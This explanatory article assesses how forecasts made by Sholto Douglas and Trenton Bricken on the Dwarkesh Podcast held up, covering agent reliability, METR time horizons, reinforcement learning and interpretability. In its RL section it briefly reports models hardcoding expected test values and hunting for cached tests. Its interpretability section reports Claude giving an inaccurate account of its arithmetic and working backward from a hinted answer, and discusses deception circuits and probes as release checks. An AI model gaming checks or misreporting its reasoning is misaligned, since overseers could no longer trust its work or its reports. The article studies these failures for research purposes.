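# Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken on the Dwarkesh Podcast: their forecasts of AI agents and automated AI research, and how they have held up

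## The two episodes and their forecasts for software agents

Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken are AI researchers who made two long appearances on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel's interview show, to talk about how large language models (LLMs) work and what they would soon be able to do. The first episode, *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think*, came out on 28 March 2024. At that point Douglas worked on the Gemini models at Google DeepMind. Bricken worked at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, on interpretability, the study of what computations inside a model produce its behaviour. The second episode, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), came out on 22 May 2025. By then Douglas had joined Bricken at Anthropic to scale up reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training in which a model tries a task and the training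 process adjusts it towards attempts that earn a reward.

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It first learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text, a stage of training called pretraining. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a browser. A chatbot can suggest a fix for a bug, while an agent opens the project, finds the bug, changes the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail.

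Both episodes are unscripted conversations among friends, and most of the forecasts are quick replies to questions. The guests also worked for companies that sell AI models, which gave them a reason to believe useful agents were close, and there were things they could not discuss. In the second episode, Douglas said he couldn't really talk about how much developers spend on hand-built training tasks and on computing power.

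In the second episode, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Patel regretted that they had not recorded predictions the year before. "Hold us accountable," Bricken answered, and Douglas then gave a forecast with a date. Patel promised a "v3" for the following year in his notes to the episode, but no third episode seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Douglas and Bricken did record an ask-me-anything episode with Patel, but it was mostly about his new book, career advice for people who expect AGI, and how he picks guests and prepares for the show.

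### Nines of reliability

Agents had not taken off in March 2024. In *How LLMs actually think*, Patel attributed this to models' inability to work on a task for hours or weeks, and asked whether longer context windows would help. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and Google already had a model with a million-token window. Douglas had worked on long context and thought people underrated it, but he rejected Patel's explanation. He said the obstacle was "nines of reliability", a measure of how close a model's success rate per step is to 100%. A 99% success rate is two nines, and 99.9% is three.

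If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$ and nothing repairs a mistake, a chain of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$.

| Success per step | Whole chain, 10 steps | Whole chain, 100 steps | Chain length with even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | about 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | about 693 steps |

Each extra nine of reliability per step lets an agent complete a chain of steps roughly ten times longer, so Douglas thought agents might arrive suddenly rather than gradually. Models of GPT-4's class weren't reliable enough, but the next increase in scale might add the missing nine, even if the model's average error in predicting text barely changed. On a 30-step job, for example, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% would raise the chance of completing the whole job from 4% to 74%.

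Bricken backed Douglas with a prize-winning paper led by Rylan Schaeffer on why abilities seem to "emerge" suddenly in larger models. If an answer counts only when the last five tokens are all correct, the score is a product of five probabilities, and steady progress on each can look like a sudden new ability. Patel objected that this just restated the difficulty of long tasks. Douglas agreed, but said that chaining steps together stops being a problem once each step succeeds 99% of the time instead of 90%. That is true for a ten-step task, but at the same rate a hundred-step task would still fail nearly two times in three.

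Fourteen months later Patel asked whether the nines were still the obstacle, and Douglas said that in retrospect they probably weren't. He now blamed missing context, changes that span many files, and the scope of the task. He thought agents could handle very hard problems if they were narrowly defined, but did worse on vague ones that require discovery and trial and error. He concluded that a model's performance depends on having a good feedback loop. (Software supplies one, because code either passes its tests or fails them.) This only partly reverses the earlier view of context, because the 2024 discussion was about how much text fits into the model, and the 2025 one was about whether the agent has the relevant facts about the job at all.

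Bricken thought the old diagnosis had been right in 2024, when people used models by copying text in and out of a chat window, and that it was still right. His evidence was that people who prompt a model well, or build good software around it, get far more out of it than the average user does. One of his examples was a long prompt that the journalist Kelsey Piper used to get ChatGPT to work out where photographs had been taken, though he admitted he hadn't compared it with a plain prompt. On this view, the model already has most of the ability, but it has to pick out the sensible actions from an enormous number of possible ones every time.

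Giving an agent the same task several times would test the two views against each other. If agents fail through random slips, the same agent should pass a task on some attempts and fail it on others. If they fail because they lack context or feedback, they should fail some tasks on every attempt.

### Success rates by the length of the task

In 2024 Douglas complained that nobody had properly studied how well models do on tasks of different lengths. Academic tests posed one exam problem at a time. SWE-bench, which uses real bug reports from software projects, came closer, but its problems take a person less than an hour. He wanted success rates for tasks that take minutes, hours and days, so that people could see how much of a job a model could automate.

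METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, built almost exactly this within a year. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and defined the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. As METR describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people are professionals with about five years' experience on average, new to the task at hand. The horizon measures difficulty and not running time, since agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, gives the curve that it fits to each model's results, which rearranges to

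$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the model's horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the success rate is one half.

In March 2025 the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had reached as much as 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. Because the tasks changed, the two horizons aren't strictly comparable. Still, going from one hour to 27 in twenty months means doubling roughly every four months, close to the 131 days that METR (2026) had fitted in January to models released since 2023.

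That curve is steep, but it has no obvious step. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-analysis, comes closest to showing one. It estimates from the data how human time converts into difficulty for a model, and finds that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's revised figures put the original GPT-4 at about three and a half minutes, at the start of this flat stretch. A fairly modest gain in ability could therefore have taken models from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of half an hour, and users may well have experienced that as the sudden arrival Douglas had in mind.

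METR's data also bear on the dispute over the nines. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures were random slips, with an even chance of success on each attempt, it would get the same result six times running on only about 3% of tasks. Its success therefore depended heavily on the task, as Douglas's later view implies. METR's November update also supports this view. METR included work that calls for judgement, such as designing new tests for AI models, and its staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

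Some evidence also supports Bricken's view. Kwa and colleagues credited the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and to models' ability to adapt to their mistakes. This ability to adapt also weakens the chain arithmetic, because an agent can notice a failed test, repair the code and still finish the task. METR also found in March 2026 that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. And an agent that fails a task six times with one prompt might succeed with a better one, which is roughly what Bricken was claiming.

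If an agent with a 27-hour horizon fails at a constant rate per hour of human work, the continuous version of Douglas's chain, its success rate on a task of $t$ hours is $2^{-t/27}$. The agent would have even odds on a 27-hour task, which is more than three working days of effort, but would reach 99% reliability, or two nines, only on tasks of about 23 minutes or less.

Real agents fit the assumption of a constant failure rate loosely at best. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. A constant failure rate would put its 80% horizon at about 3.9 hours, but METR's fitted value was only a little over one hour. Part of that gap comes from the fitted curve, which is very sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks. METR tried other reasonable curves, which lowered the 50% figure by up to 35% and raised the 80% figure by up to 100%. At those extremes, the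 two figures would be nearly consistent with a constant failure rate. Nobody has measured the 99% horizon. METR says this would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. The 23 minutes is therefore an illustration, and it is too high if agents fail more often on short tasks than a constant rate implies.

### The day-of-work forecast

In May 2025, Douglas forecast that between the end of that year and the following May there would be software agents able to do "close to a day's worth of work for a junior engineer", or alternatively a couple of hours of quite competent, independent work. Bricken agreed, and added that models' abilities were uneven, since a model could already save someone a whole day on routine website code.

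The forecast was somewhat above the trend. A month earlier, METR had measured the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about an hour and a half. At METR's published doubling time of seven months, horizons would grow from there to roughly five hours by May 2026.

At the end of 2025 the longest horizon METR had measured belonged to Claude Opus 4.5: 289 minutes as first published and 320 after a revision in January, with a range of 170 to 729. Even the bottom of that range is nearly three hours, so at even odds the couple-of-hours version had come true at the earliest date Douglas allowed. The day-of-work version followed in February with Opus 4.6 and its 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for that figure. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, and by March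 she thought this much too low. (METR's 27 hours in November landed close to her guess after all, on different tasks.)

The 12-hour figure is uncertain, and it falls to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR leaves out the tasks it has made public, though Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. None of this vindicates the forecast's critics, because seven hours is still close to a day's work.

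Reliability is the larger reservation. "Quite competent, independent work" suggests a success rate above 50%, and at 80% Opus 4.6 managed tasks of a bit over an hour, or perhaps two hours with a different fitted curve. METR's tasks are also cleaner than most paid work, with full instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. For well-specified tasks at a 50% success rate, Douglas's forecast came true about three months before its deadline, but METR's figures don't support it at the reliability an employer would want before leaving an engineer to work alone for the day.

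### Trials with working developers

METR was running a very different experiment when Douglas made his forecast. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers supplied 246 tasks, mostly an hour or two long, from their own projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

So in the same months, models had a horizon of about an hour on METR's test tasks and slowed experts down on jobs of about that length. The most likely explanation is that these developers knew their projects well, while the people METR timed for its horizons were new to each task. An agent that starts without any context has far less to offer someone who already has it. That fits Douglas's second diagnosis better than his first.

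In August 2025, METR began a follow-up with 57 developers (10 of them from the first trial) and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), so both intervals include zero.

METR doesn't trust these numbers, partly because developers' working habits had changed. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also put some off. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them by hand, and one compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Others ran several agents at once, which made the hours spent on any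 one task hard to measure. The missing developers and tasks are probably those with the most to gain from AI, so the true saving was probably larger. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially. That seems right, but the conclusion rests more on interviews and the likely direction of the bias than on the measured effect.

Later in the year, METR tried one of the alternatives it had considered, giving every participant the same task. In the pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared one model with another and did not measure the gain over working without AI.

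Evidence from companies suggests that "independent" was the weak part of the forecast. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted coding assistants and agents. Both tools made coding more productive, but the gain did not fully carry over into finished software. The agents did real work, but code review was the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, a larger share of changes had to be revised, and people spent more of their time checking the agents' work.

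Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google released about AI use in their own research. By his calculation, the trend implied a time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026, four months after Douglas's window closed. That was 133 times the figure for OpenAI's real work at 80% success, which would put OpenAI's own horizon at about 12 minutes. The ratio overstates the case against METR, because Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from a separate index of capability and METR did not measure it. He also acknowledges the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. But the 12-minute figure doesn't depend on METR's trend being right, and if it is even roughly correct, agents in mid-2026 were still far from two hours of dependable work on the messy problems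 of a research company.

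## Reinforcement learning and the forecasts for office work

Douglas's forecasts about agents depended on reinforcement learning, and in March 2024 he was cautious about it. In *How LLMs actually think*, Patel imagined a company of AI agents trained together on one signal, such as whether the company made a profit. Douglas called this "the dream of reinforcement learning". He thought a single sparse reward would be enough given enough attempts, but he didn't expect this to be the first approach to work. He thought people would need to guide the models closely for some time.

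Fourteen months later he told Patel that RL in language models had "finally worked". This was a limited reversal, because he meant competitive programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. He thought broad goals such as making money on the internet might enter training over the following year or two.

### How the training works

The method that worked was RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the model's answer is correct, for example by running a unit test or comparing it with a known answer. The model attempts each problem several times, and the program gives each attempt a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely.

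GRPO, a common choice of algorithm, compares the attempts at a problem with one another. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, the algorithm pushes the model towards it (or away from it, if the number is negative) with strength

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25, so each success gets a push of about +1.7 and each failure one of about −0.6. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only about an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight will contain a success it can learn from.

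Bricken had made the same point in 2024, saying that a model can't train on a reward it never earns. Game-playing systems avoid the problem because one side always wins. Douglas said in 2025 that pretraining solves it for language models. In RL papers from around 2017, the learning curve stayed flat for a long time while the system learned the basics. A pretrained model can already solve some of the tasks, so it starts to improve at once. Bricken described pretraining as a very dense reward because the model gets feedback on every token, while RL may give it one signal for a whole task.

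The check can also fail. Douglas said that models sometimes write the expected values straight into their code, or look through cached files to find the tests. In mathematics, a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) found that rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers reduced this kind of cheating in small models.

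### Does RL add abilities?

Patel put it to his guests that RL might only be narrowing down what a model could already do, and mentioned a paper from Tsinghua University. In it, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on mathematics, code and visual problems. For mathematics they mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, plus Llama 3.1 8B. Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

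$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

so a model that gets a problem right 1% of the time has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

With one attempt at each problem, the RL-trained models did better. With tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. The researchers read the base model's successful attempts at the hardest grade-school problems it could solve and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 out of 25, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. The result was stronger than Patel's summary, in which the base model only caught up.

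Training can shrink the set of problems a model can solve even as it raises the model's average score. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time, and RL raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average score on one attempt rises from 11% to 45%, but pass@128 falls from 96% to 50%.

Douglas replied that the study had used Llama and Qwen models and, he thought, far less computing power for RL than had gone into the base models. He treats compute as a rough measure of how much new knowledge training adds. DeepMind's systems for Go and chess had surpassed human play by learning from reward alone, so he saw nothing in RL that stops a model from learning new things. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would change the result. They tried 32 attempts per problem in training instead of 8, which helped slightly, but the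 base model still did better in the end.

AI companies did go on to use far more RL. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from later training alone. This shows RL is very useful but doesn't settle the dispute, since both sides expect RL to raise scores on a single attempt.

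The more direct tests use small models. Zhang and colleagues trained models of 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew that pretraining had covered only problems with 2 to 10 operations. On those problems, RL raised the single-attempt score but not pass@128. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42%, as long as the model practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations, slightly longer than those in pretraining. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found that a model can carry out every step of a task reliably and still learn nothing from RL if it never puts the steps together. A modest amount of direct training on the combined steps was enough for the model to start learning from RL.

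Another test supports the Tsinghua result on familiar problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 tries at each. Much of the gain from short training runs was in formatting, which fits Douglas's remark that training on a single example mostly teaches a model to format its answers and backtrack. But longer training improved more than formatting, since another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41% even when the graders ignored formatting.

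For agents, the evidence leans somewhat more towards Douglas. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching. Where the second search depended on the result of the first, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 questions in up to 64 attempts each, and the base model solved 77. The trained agent gained five questions and lost one. Six changes would split at least that favourably by chance about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence. The agent also gained five and lost one on questions with two independent searches, and pooling the two sets lowers the figure to about 2%.

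*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect. After three rounds of RL on search tasks, the better of the trained agent's two attempts beat the best of the base model's sixteen. The trained agent also solved, at least some of the time, 37% of the questions that the base model had failed sixteen times. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a base model that gets a question right 3% of the time will fail it sixteen times in a row 61% of the time, and sixteen new attempts would then include a success 39% of the time without any training. The first result doesn't have this problem, but sixteen attempts is far fewer than the hundreds in some of the Tsinghua comparisons.

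RL can therefore probably add abilities, mainly at the edge of what a model can already do, and Douglas was right that the Tsinghua study didn't show a fixed limit. How much it adds per unit of compute at the leading companies is much less clear. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* cites Toby Ord's estimate that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to give a boost comparable to one GPT generation. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* objects that the data on RL scaling are thin, and that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3.

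Bricken gave a more practical answer and returned to the nines of reliability. A model that files an expense report correctly once in a thousand attempts is no use to someone who wants it filed.

### From code to computer use

Patel asked whether there was public evidence that RL on mathematics and code carries over to other fields. Douglas cited work by OpenAI in which doctors wrote criteria for grading answers to medical questions, and models were good enough to both answer the questions and grade the answers. As a rule of thumb, he said, a model can probably apply any criteria that a person without special training could. Work that needs taste is harder, and he thought AI would help win a Nobel Prize before it wrote a Pulitzer-winning novel.

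The medical example shows how to build rewards for a new field, which isn't quite what Patel had asked. Douglas expected skills to transfer between tasks as RL compute grew, and based this on an analogy with earlier models. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 were good mainly at their own tasks, while GPT-4 had trained on so much that it generalised across them. The small tests from 2026 show transfer between neighbouring tasks. In *KARL*, RL on one kind of search question raised the score on a quite different kind from 45.9 to 50.8. But Zhai and colleagues found that RL on search didn't change the number of mathematics problems their agent could solve, which stayed at 84 out of 100. Both experiments were far smaller than the scale Douglas had in mind.

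He also saw no basic difference between coding and computer use (operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard). A model can take in a screen as tokens and locate things in an image, so the only extra difficulty was that feedback loops were slightly harder to set up. He blamed the slow progress on priorities, because the companies were short of people and coding was more valuable and more tractable. Researchers also cared more about tests they found hard themselves, so a model that beat them in a mathematics competition impressed them more than one that could build a spreadsheet.

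Patel (2025) gave his reasons for doubt in a June essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He argued that an agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the task right, that images take more computing power than text, and that no collection of recorded computer use is comparable to the text on the internet. The last objection looks the strongest, because pretraining supplies the first successes that RL needs, and Qu's models stalled without them.

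### The computer-use forecasts

Patel pressed for predictions with dates, and Douglas gave most of the answers.

| Due | Task | Forecast in May 2025 | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Apply three Photoshop effects in sequence | Yes | Plausible, but the forecast named no success rate |
| May 2026 | Book a flight | Yes | Same |
| May 2026 | Do someone's taxes with a high degree of trust | No | Probably right |
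| End of 2026 | Fill in receipts and expense reports reliably | Yes | Not yet due |
| End of 2026 | Flag the points it is unsure about | Yes | Not yet due |

Douglas answered "totally" on both Photoshop and flights. Each takes a person a few minutes, far less than the 12-hour software tasks that the best agent completed half the time in February 2026. If computer use had come anywhere near coding by May, agents could do both at least some of the time. But METR's time horizons cover software and research tasks, so we can't tell from them whether it had. A coding agent might also apply the effects with a script instead of the mouse, which would get the task done but wouldn't support Douglas's claim about computer use.

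The "no" on taxes is easier to score. Douglas thought an agent could click through TurboTax by May 2026 but might well miss something. Even in software, where agents are strongest, Claude Opus 4.6 was 80% reliable only on tasks of a bit over an hour. Gathering a year's receipts can take much longer than that, and few people would accept a one-in-five chance of a wrong tax return.

Patel later wrote that his guests expected an agent to handle a tax return by the end of 2026, from searching the inbox to filing. In the episode, Douglas said this depended on whether "someone cares about it", meaning whether somebody at an AI company did some RL on the tax code. He was firm only about expense reports, to which he said "absolutely". By his reasoning, these should be among the first office tasks to be automated, since a program can check the date and amount on a receipt. Handling expense reports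 reliably would still require very high accuracy, since an agent that handles each receipt correctly 99% of the time will make at least one mistake in 26% of reports with thirty receipts.

Patel also wanted the agent to ask him about doubtful cases, such as whether a stay at an Airbnb had been for work. Douglas thought agents would do this by the end of 2026, though he expected it to be tricky to get right every time. The basic training method discourages such questions because it gives a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else. An agent gets no credit for admitting doubt, so it does better by guessing. Developers would have to reward good questions specifically.

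Douglas qualified his forecasts in two ways. The first was the condition "if someone cares about it". The second was that if agents were excellent at software but still poor at computer use, perhaps everyone had stayed focused on software. He didn't expect that outcome, and said he would be extremely surprised if even weakly robust computer-use agents hadn't arrived by May 2026. Still, with both qualifications he could attribute almost any failure to developers' priorities. That defence was already weaker by December 2025, when Patel described a supply chain of companies building RL environments to teach models to use web browsers and Excel, so developers evidently did care about ordinary office software, if not about tax law.

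### The drop-in office worker

The broadest forecast remains open. Douglas expected a "drop-in white collar worker", an AI that a company could put into an office job like a new employee. He thought this very likely within two years (by May 2027) and almost certain within five. Bricken added that office work would be automated within five years even if progress in AI stalled, because companies could collect data on each job and train models on it. He thought this would cost little compared with the workers' salaries, even if people had to "hand spoon every single task to the model".

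The two claims differ because a drop-in worker would learn the job after arriving, while a hand-fed model needs somebody to prepare the job in advance. Patel's main objection is about this difference. In his June 2025 essay, he said he had spent over a hundred hours building small tools from language models, and rated the models five out of ten at jobs like tidying up transcripts. He was more bothered that they never got better with practice, as his human editors had. He compared prompting to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and handing written notes to the next one. He thought that if progress stalled, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He put even odds on AI doing his business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and on AI learning on the job as well as a person by 2032.

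Bricken had already asked whether Patel was giving the models enough context, and had pointed out that people also need a demonstration before they can use unfamiliar software. He thought the models were probably still much smaller than the human brain, and larger models learn from fewer examples. Douglas expected models to begin learning on the job within a year or two. He wasn't sure whether they could do this by keeping written notes or would have to be trained separately for each user. One commenter on Patel's essay argued that the gap between people and models is a matter of degree. People learn at work by noticing what went well and adjusting, which is roughly what RL does, but models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples.

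AI companies were paying to train models on Excel. By December 2025 Patel was arguing that this had little point if models would soon learn on the job, and that if they wouldn't, AGI wasn't close. He accepted that it makes sense to teach common tools once, but thought most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace. His example was a biologist who has to recognise a certain kind of cell in slides prepared her lab's way. He expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought human-level continual learning could take another five to ten years.

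Some evidence from 2026 supports the use of written notes. The agents in *KARL* summarise their own records during a long search, and without this step accuracy fell from 57% to 39%. When the RL-trained model wrote the summaries for an untrained one, the untrained model's accuracy rose from 44% to 54%. Patel had called such summaries brittle, and RL evidently makes them better. But this memory covers only a single search, while a good editor would also need to remember what Patel liked six months ago.

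Evidence from workplaces fits Patel's view better. Developers in METR's first trial worked more slowly with AI, as he would expect if models lack knowledge of the job, though newer models seem to have reduced the slowdown. The firms that Chen and Stratton followed still needed people to review their agents' work, so the agents fell short of being drop-in workers even in the field where agents are best.

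Patel also compared AI companies' revenue with the pay of knowledge workers, who earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. In December 2025 he put the revenue at roughly a ten-thousandth of that pay. The comparison overstates the gap in ability, because an agent that did a whole job for 1% of the salary would bring in only 1% of the money. But even if agents charged that little, doing all of this work would bring in about 100 times the revenue he cited.

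Bricken's version of the forecast may never get a fair test, because it was about what would happen if progress stalled, which it has not.

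## Forecasts about understanding how models work inside

A company that gives an office job to an AI has to trust it, and interpretability, Bricken's field, is one way to check whether that trust is justified. These forecasts differ from the ones about agents because Bricken and his colleagues had to do the work to make them come true.

### More concepts than neurons

A language model contains layers of simple units called neurons, each of which outputs a number. Models are hard to read because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. In *How LLMs actually think*, Bricken said that one neuron might respond to "Chinese", fish, trees and the full stops in web addresses. He explained this by superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern of activity across many neurons.

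Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Treat their outputs as coordinates on a plane, and give three concepts directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The dot product of the activity with a concept's direction gives a reading of how strongly that concept is present. If only the first concept is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so ignoring negative readings gives the right answer. If the first two are present, their readings are 0.5 each and the third is −1, so the same rule still identifies the right concepts, though the readings are half as strong. If all three are present, they cancel out and the activity is (0, 0), the same as if none were present.

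Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are present at once. This holds for text because each concept is rare. Hardly any sentences are about the Golden Gate Bridge, for example. Superposition also explains why single neurons are so confusing, since the first neuron here changes with all three concepts. Real models have far more room for concepts than this example, because two random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space typically overlap by only about 3%.

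A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the packing, a method Bricken usually calls dictionary learning. It turns the model's activity $x$ into a longer list of feature strengths $f$, and then rebuilds the activity from that list:

$$f = \max(0,\ Ex + e), \qquad \hat{x} = Df, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The columns of $D$ are the features' directions. The first part of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activity, and the second penalises the use of many features. In the two-neuron example, the activity (1, 0) could mean the first concept at strength 1, or the first at strength 2 and the other two at strength 1 each, which adds up to the same point. The strengths total 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the penalty favours the simpler reading.

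Nobody specifies in advance which features the autoencoder should find. People or other models label the features afterwards by looking at the text that activates them. Larger autoencoders find more specific features. Where a small one may find a single feature for birds, a larger one will split it into ravens, eagles and sparrows. Bricken told Patel in 2025 that Anthropic's first attempt found up to 16,000 features in a tiny model, and that its next one found up to 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet.

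In 2024 he had said it would count against the whole approach if researchers strongly activated a feature, such as one for marriage, and the model's output didn't change to match. The feature would then be only a pattern in the data. At least some features pass this test. When Anthropic later strongly activated a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model claimed to be the bridge and suggested eating chocolate chip cookies on it.

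### Adding 36 and 59

A circuit is a set of features across a model's layers that work together on a task. In 2024 the best example Bricken could give was a small mechanism that, when "Mr." appears a second time, finds the name that followed it the first time and copies it. Patel said this wasn't reasoning.

A year later, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which Bricken co-authored, provided better examples by tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One circuit adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). One path estimates the rough size of the sum, and the other works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate places the sum between 88 and 97, for example, and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95.

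When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the method taught in schools, in which you add the 6 and the 9 and carry the 1. This is probably because it learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without them. Its explanation is wrong, though not a lie in the ordinary sense, and nobody could have discovered the error by asking it more questions.

In a more worrying example, the researchers asked Claude for a cosine it couldn't calculate and gave it a hint at the answer. Its written working looked like a calculation, but the circuit showed that it had started from the hint and chosen intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

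The researchers have experimental evidence for these circuits, because they could change them and observe the effect on the model's answers. When the model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When the researchers swapped those features for California ones, it answered "Sacramento". The inference is simple, but it requires much more than copying a name.

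In March 2024 a third of Bricken's team was working on circuits, and he guessed that it would take another six months, until late September 2024, "before that's really working well". Anthropic published these results on 27 March 2025, a year after the episode, which was twice as long as he had guessed. The tools presumably worked inside the company somewhat earlier, but "really working well" is a generous description even for March 2025. Anthropic said that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words. Even if the effort grew only in proportion to length, a 5,000-word chain of reasoning would take hundreds of hours.

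Bricken was also optimistic about how fast his field had been moving. In the second episode he said it had produced a major breakthrough roughly every six months, but the breakthroughs he then listed were about nine months apart.

### The release test for GPT-7

In 2024, Patel asked Bricken what it would take for him to approve the release of a very capable future model, which they called GPT-7. Bricken said he'd need much more progress in interpretability before he was comfortable with that. Ideally, his team would find a robust circuit for deception that "lights up when the model knows" it isn't telling the whole truth. He wanted the circuit to be specific enough that it wouldn't respond when a model thinks about a professor's feelings to help with an email, or when it merely recognises that someone in a story has lied.

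Douglas suggested also disabling the circuit and then running many tests to see whether the bad behaviour comes back. Bricken acknowledged that models have backups, which complicates this. In some known cases, when researchers disable one part of a model, other parts take over its job.

Patel asked why they needed any of this when they could use a linear probe. To make one, researchers collect the model's activity $x$ on examples they have labelled honest or deceptive, then fit a direction $w$ and a threshold so that $w \cdot x$ separates the two groups. Bricken objected that you need to know what you're looking for. A space with thousands of dimensions also contains many directions that happen to separate the examples for the wrong reason. He said one well-known attempt to find a direction for truth was replicating badly. A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, so it might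 find something nobody thought to look for.

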